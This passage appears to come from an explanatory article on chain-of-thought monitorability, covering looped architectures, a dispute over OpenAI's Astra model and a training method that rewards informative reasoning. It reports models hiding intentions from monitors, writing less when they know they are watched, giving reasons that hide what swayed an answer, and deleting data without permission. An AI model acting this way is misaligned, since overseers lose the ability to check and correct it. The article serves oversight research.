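OpenAI followed this up in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). Of the four factors it examines, pretraining and architecture mainly affect what a model can do without writing, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase the model's control over what it writes.

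Pretraining is the first stage, in which a network learns to predict text. Developers measure the result by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum covers all N tokens of a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to 1/2 would reduce the perplexity to 2, so lower is better. The November study found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their reasoning. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures.

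This correlation can't show that lower perplexity is the cause, because base models with lower perplexity are usually also larger. But pretraining normally aims to lower perplexity, so if the link holds, a developer that never trains the chain of thought directly will still produce models that need it less.

OpenAI reports that Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of the company's earlier models. This appears to contradict the March result, but both can be right because "reinforcement learning" covers very different kinds of training. OLMo was trained on mathematics, whereas a commercial model also learns to follow instructions and use tools, and some of that skill may carry over to its reasoning. This is only a guess, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause in September. The March result therefore can't support a general claim that more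 training makes it harder for models to control their reasoning.

The November study acknowledges that the two abilities are imperfect proxies but concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

### Computation between the words

A model's architecture can move work out of the text more directly. An ordinary Transformer has to write the next token to continue a long computation. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) explains the alternative, known as a looped Transformer or recurrent depth. This design passes the activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, with no readable output between passes.

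If a network of 60 layers runs its middle 20 four times, each token passes through 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers. The network can then perform roughly twice as many unwritten steps in sequence as it could if it ran each layer once. Opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah's measure, would rise accordingly, but the model might still write a chain of thought of the same length.

Looping is attractive partly because it can save computation. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy. Kahn also describes Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the last few thousand tokens of reasoning but discards much of the text in between. Like compaction, this removes text from the model's input, and that text will also be missing from the record unless the controller has stored a copy.

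How much a looped model's text reveals depends on the amount of looping, which developers rarely publish. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to report the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across their most capable models, including ones they use only internally. Independent evaluators could check the reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the designs.

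### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The issue became public in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of Astra. According to Kahn, several OpenAI researchers called the report alarmist and said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to publish details later. The system card mentions architectural changes but doesn't describe them. Astra probably uses some recurrent depth, but the extent is not public. There were also reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the visible reasoning to improve the model's abilities, but the company had not confirmed them when TNW published *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

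OpenAI did confirm the decline. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's chains of thought revealed less than Sol's own at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed at greater lengths.

It remained in a few tests, one of which resembles the insurer's problem. When the experimenter added a patient's opinion to a health question, Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. In the same test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which was an improvement. For such influences, a customer who reads only the answer might learn more from Astra, the newer model, while an auditor with the full reasoning would learn less from that reasoning. Across all the tests, monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra, while monitors that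 saw everything generally did worse.

OpenAI decided it could release Astra because it behaved better than Sol. In simulations of 54,218 internal programming tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behaviour when the reasoning has become harder to monitor, because the monitor may have missed more. But many of these behaviours, such as deleting data without permission, are visible in the model's actions.

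The critics worried mostly about what would come next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard.

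The two sides also disagree about the cause. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the text. The first claim covers only control, and OpenAI's own November study found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, so looping could still have contributed to Astra's shorter texts. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that the pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought, a possible cause that OpenAI did not discuss. It also argues that OpenAI's explanation, if correct, is more worrying, because a decline that comes from ability alone would recur with every better model.

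All these measurements are for GPT-6 Astra, and they may not hold for GPT-6.2, which replaced it. OpenAI has said it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds other ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is.

### Findings from outside the companies

Other models show the same pattern as Astra. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that when AISI tested leading models before release, many of the properties that make a system monitorable were weakening. Some were weakening faster than AISI had expected when it published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) in May. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as less monitorable than its earlier models.

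AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models omit content in normal use.

Models also seem to notice more and more often that they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they were told about a monitor. These findings make every score in this field less certain, because a model may write differently for an experimenter than for an insurer. In ordinary use, where nobody has mentioned a monitor, it could write more openly or less openly.

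AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Training for more informative reasoning

Developers may be able to reverse it deliberately. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an additional stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information. In its simplest form, for a given prompt with chain of thought C and answer A, it is

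I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C)

where H is the entropy that Jia, Benton and Easley also use. Suppose that, given the same claim file many times, the model pays in half of the runs and refers the claim to an adjuster in the other half. Without the text, the uncertainty about the action is 1 bit. If each chain of thought makes clear which action will follow, no uncertainty remains and I(C; A) is 1 bit. If the model writes the same noncommittal page whatever it then does, I(C; A) is zero. Training towards a higher value pushes the model away from the noncommittal page.

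The method needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour and no monitor. Baker's model had learned to satisfy a monitor by hiding what the monitor was meant to detect. This method does not penalize a model for writing down a bad intention, and it rewards the model for stating the intention if that helps to predict the output.

Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing for different reasons. One had learned to write shorter chains of thought, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained further on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses from the chain of thought, which also became more relevant to the final answer.

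The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method would work on a model like Astra. An identifiable round of training had caused the damage in the first three models, whereas Astra's reasoning may be short because the model needs little of it. The reward also puts pressure on the chain of thought, even if that pressure is towards openness, and OpenAI tries to avoid such pressure.

Like Jia and colleagues' completeness formula, this measure can give a perfect score to a text that doesn't reveal what led to the answer. If the insurer's model wrote "sudden leak, so pay" before every payment and "cause unclear, so refer" before every referral, its text would score the full bit without mentioning the broker's email.
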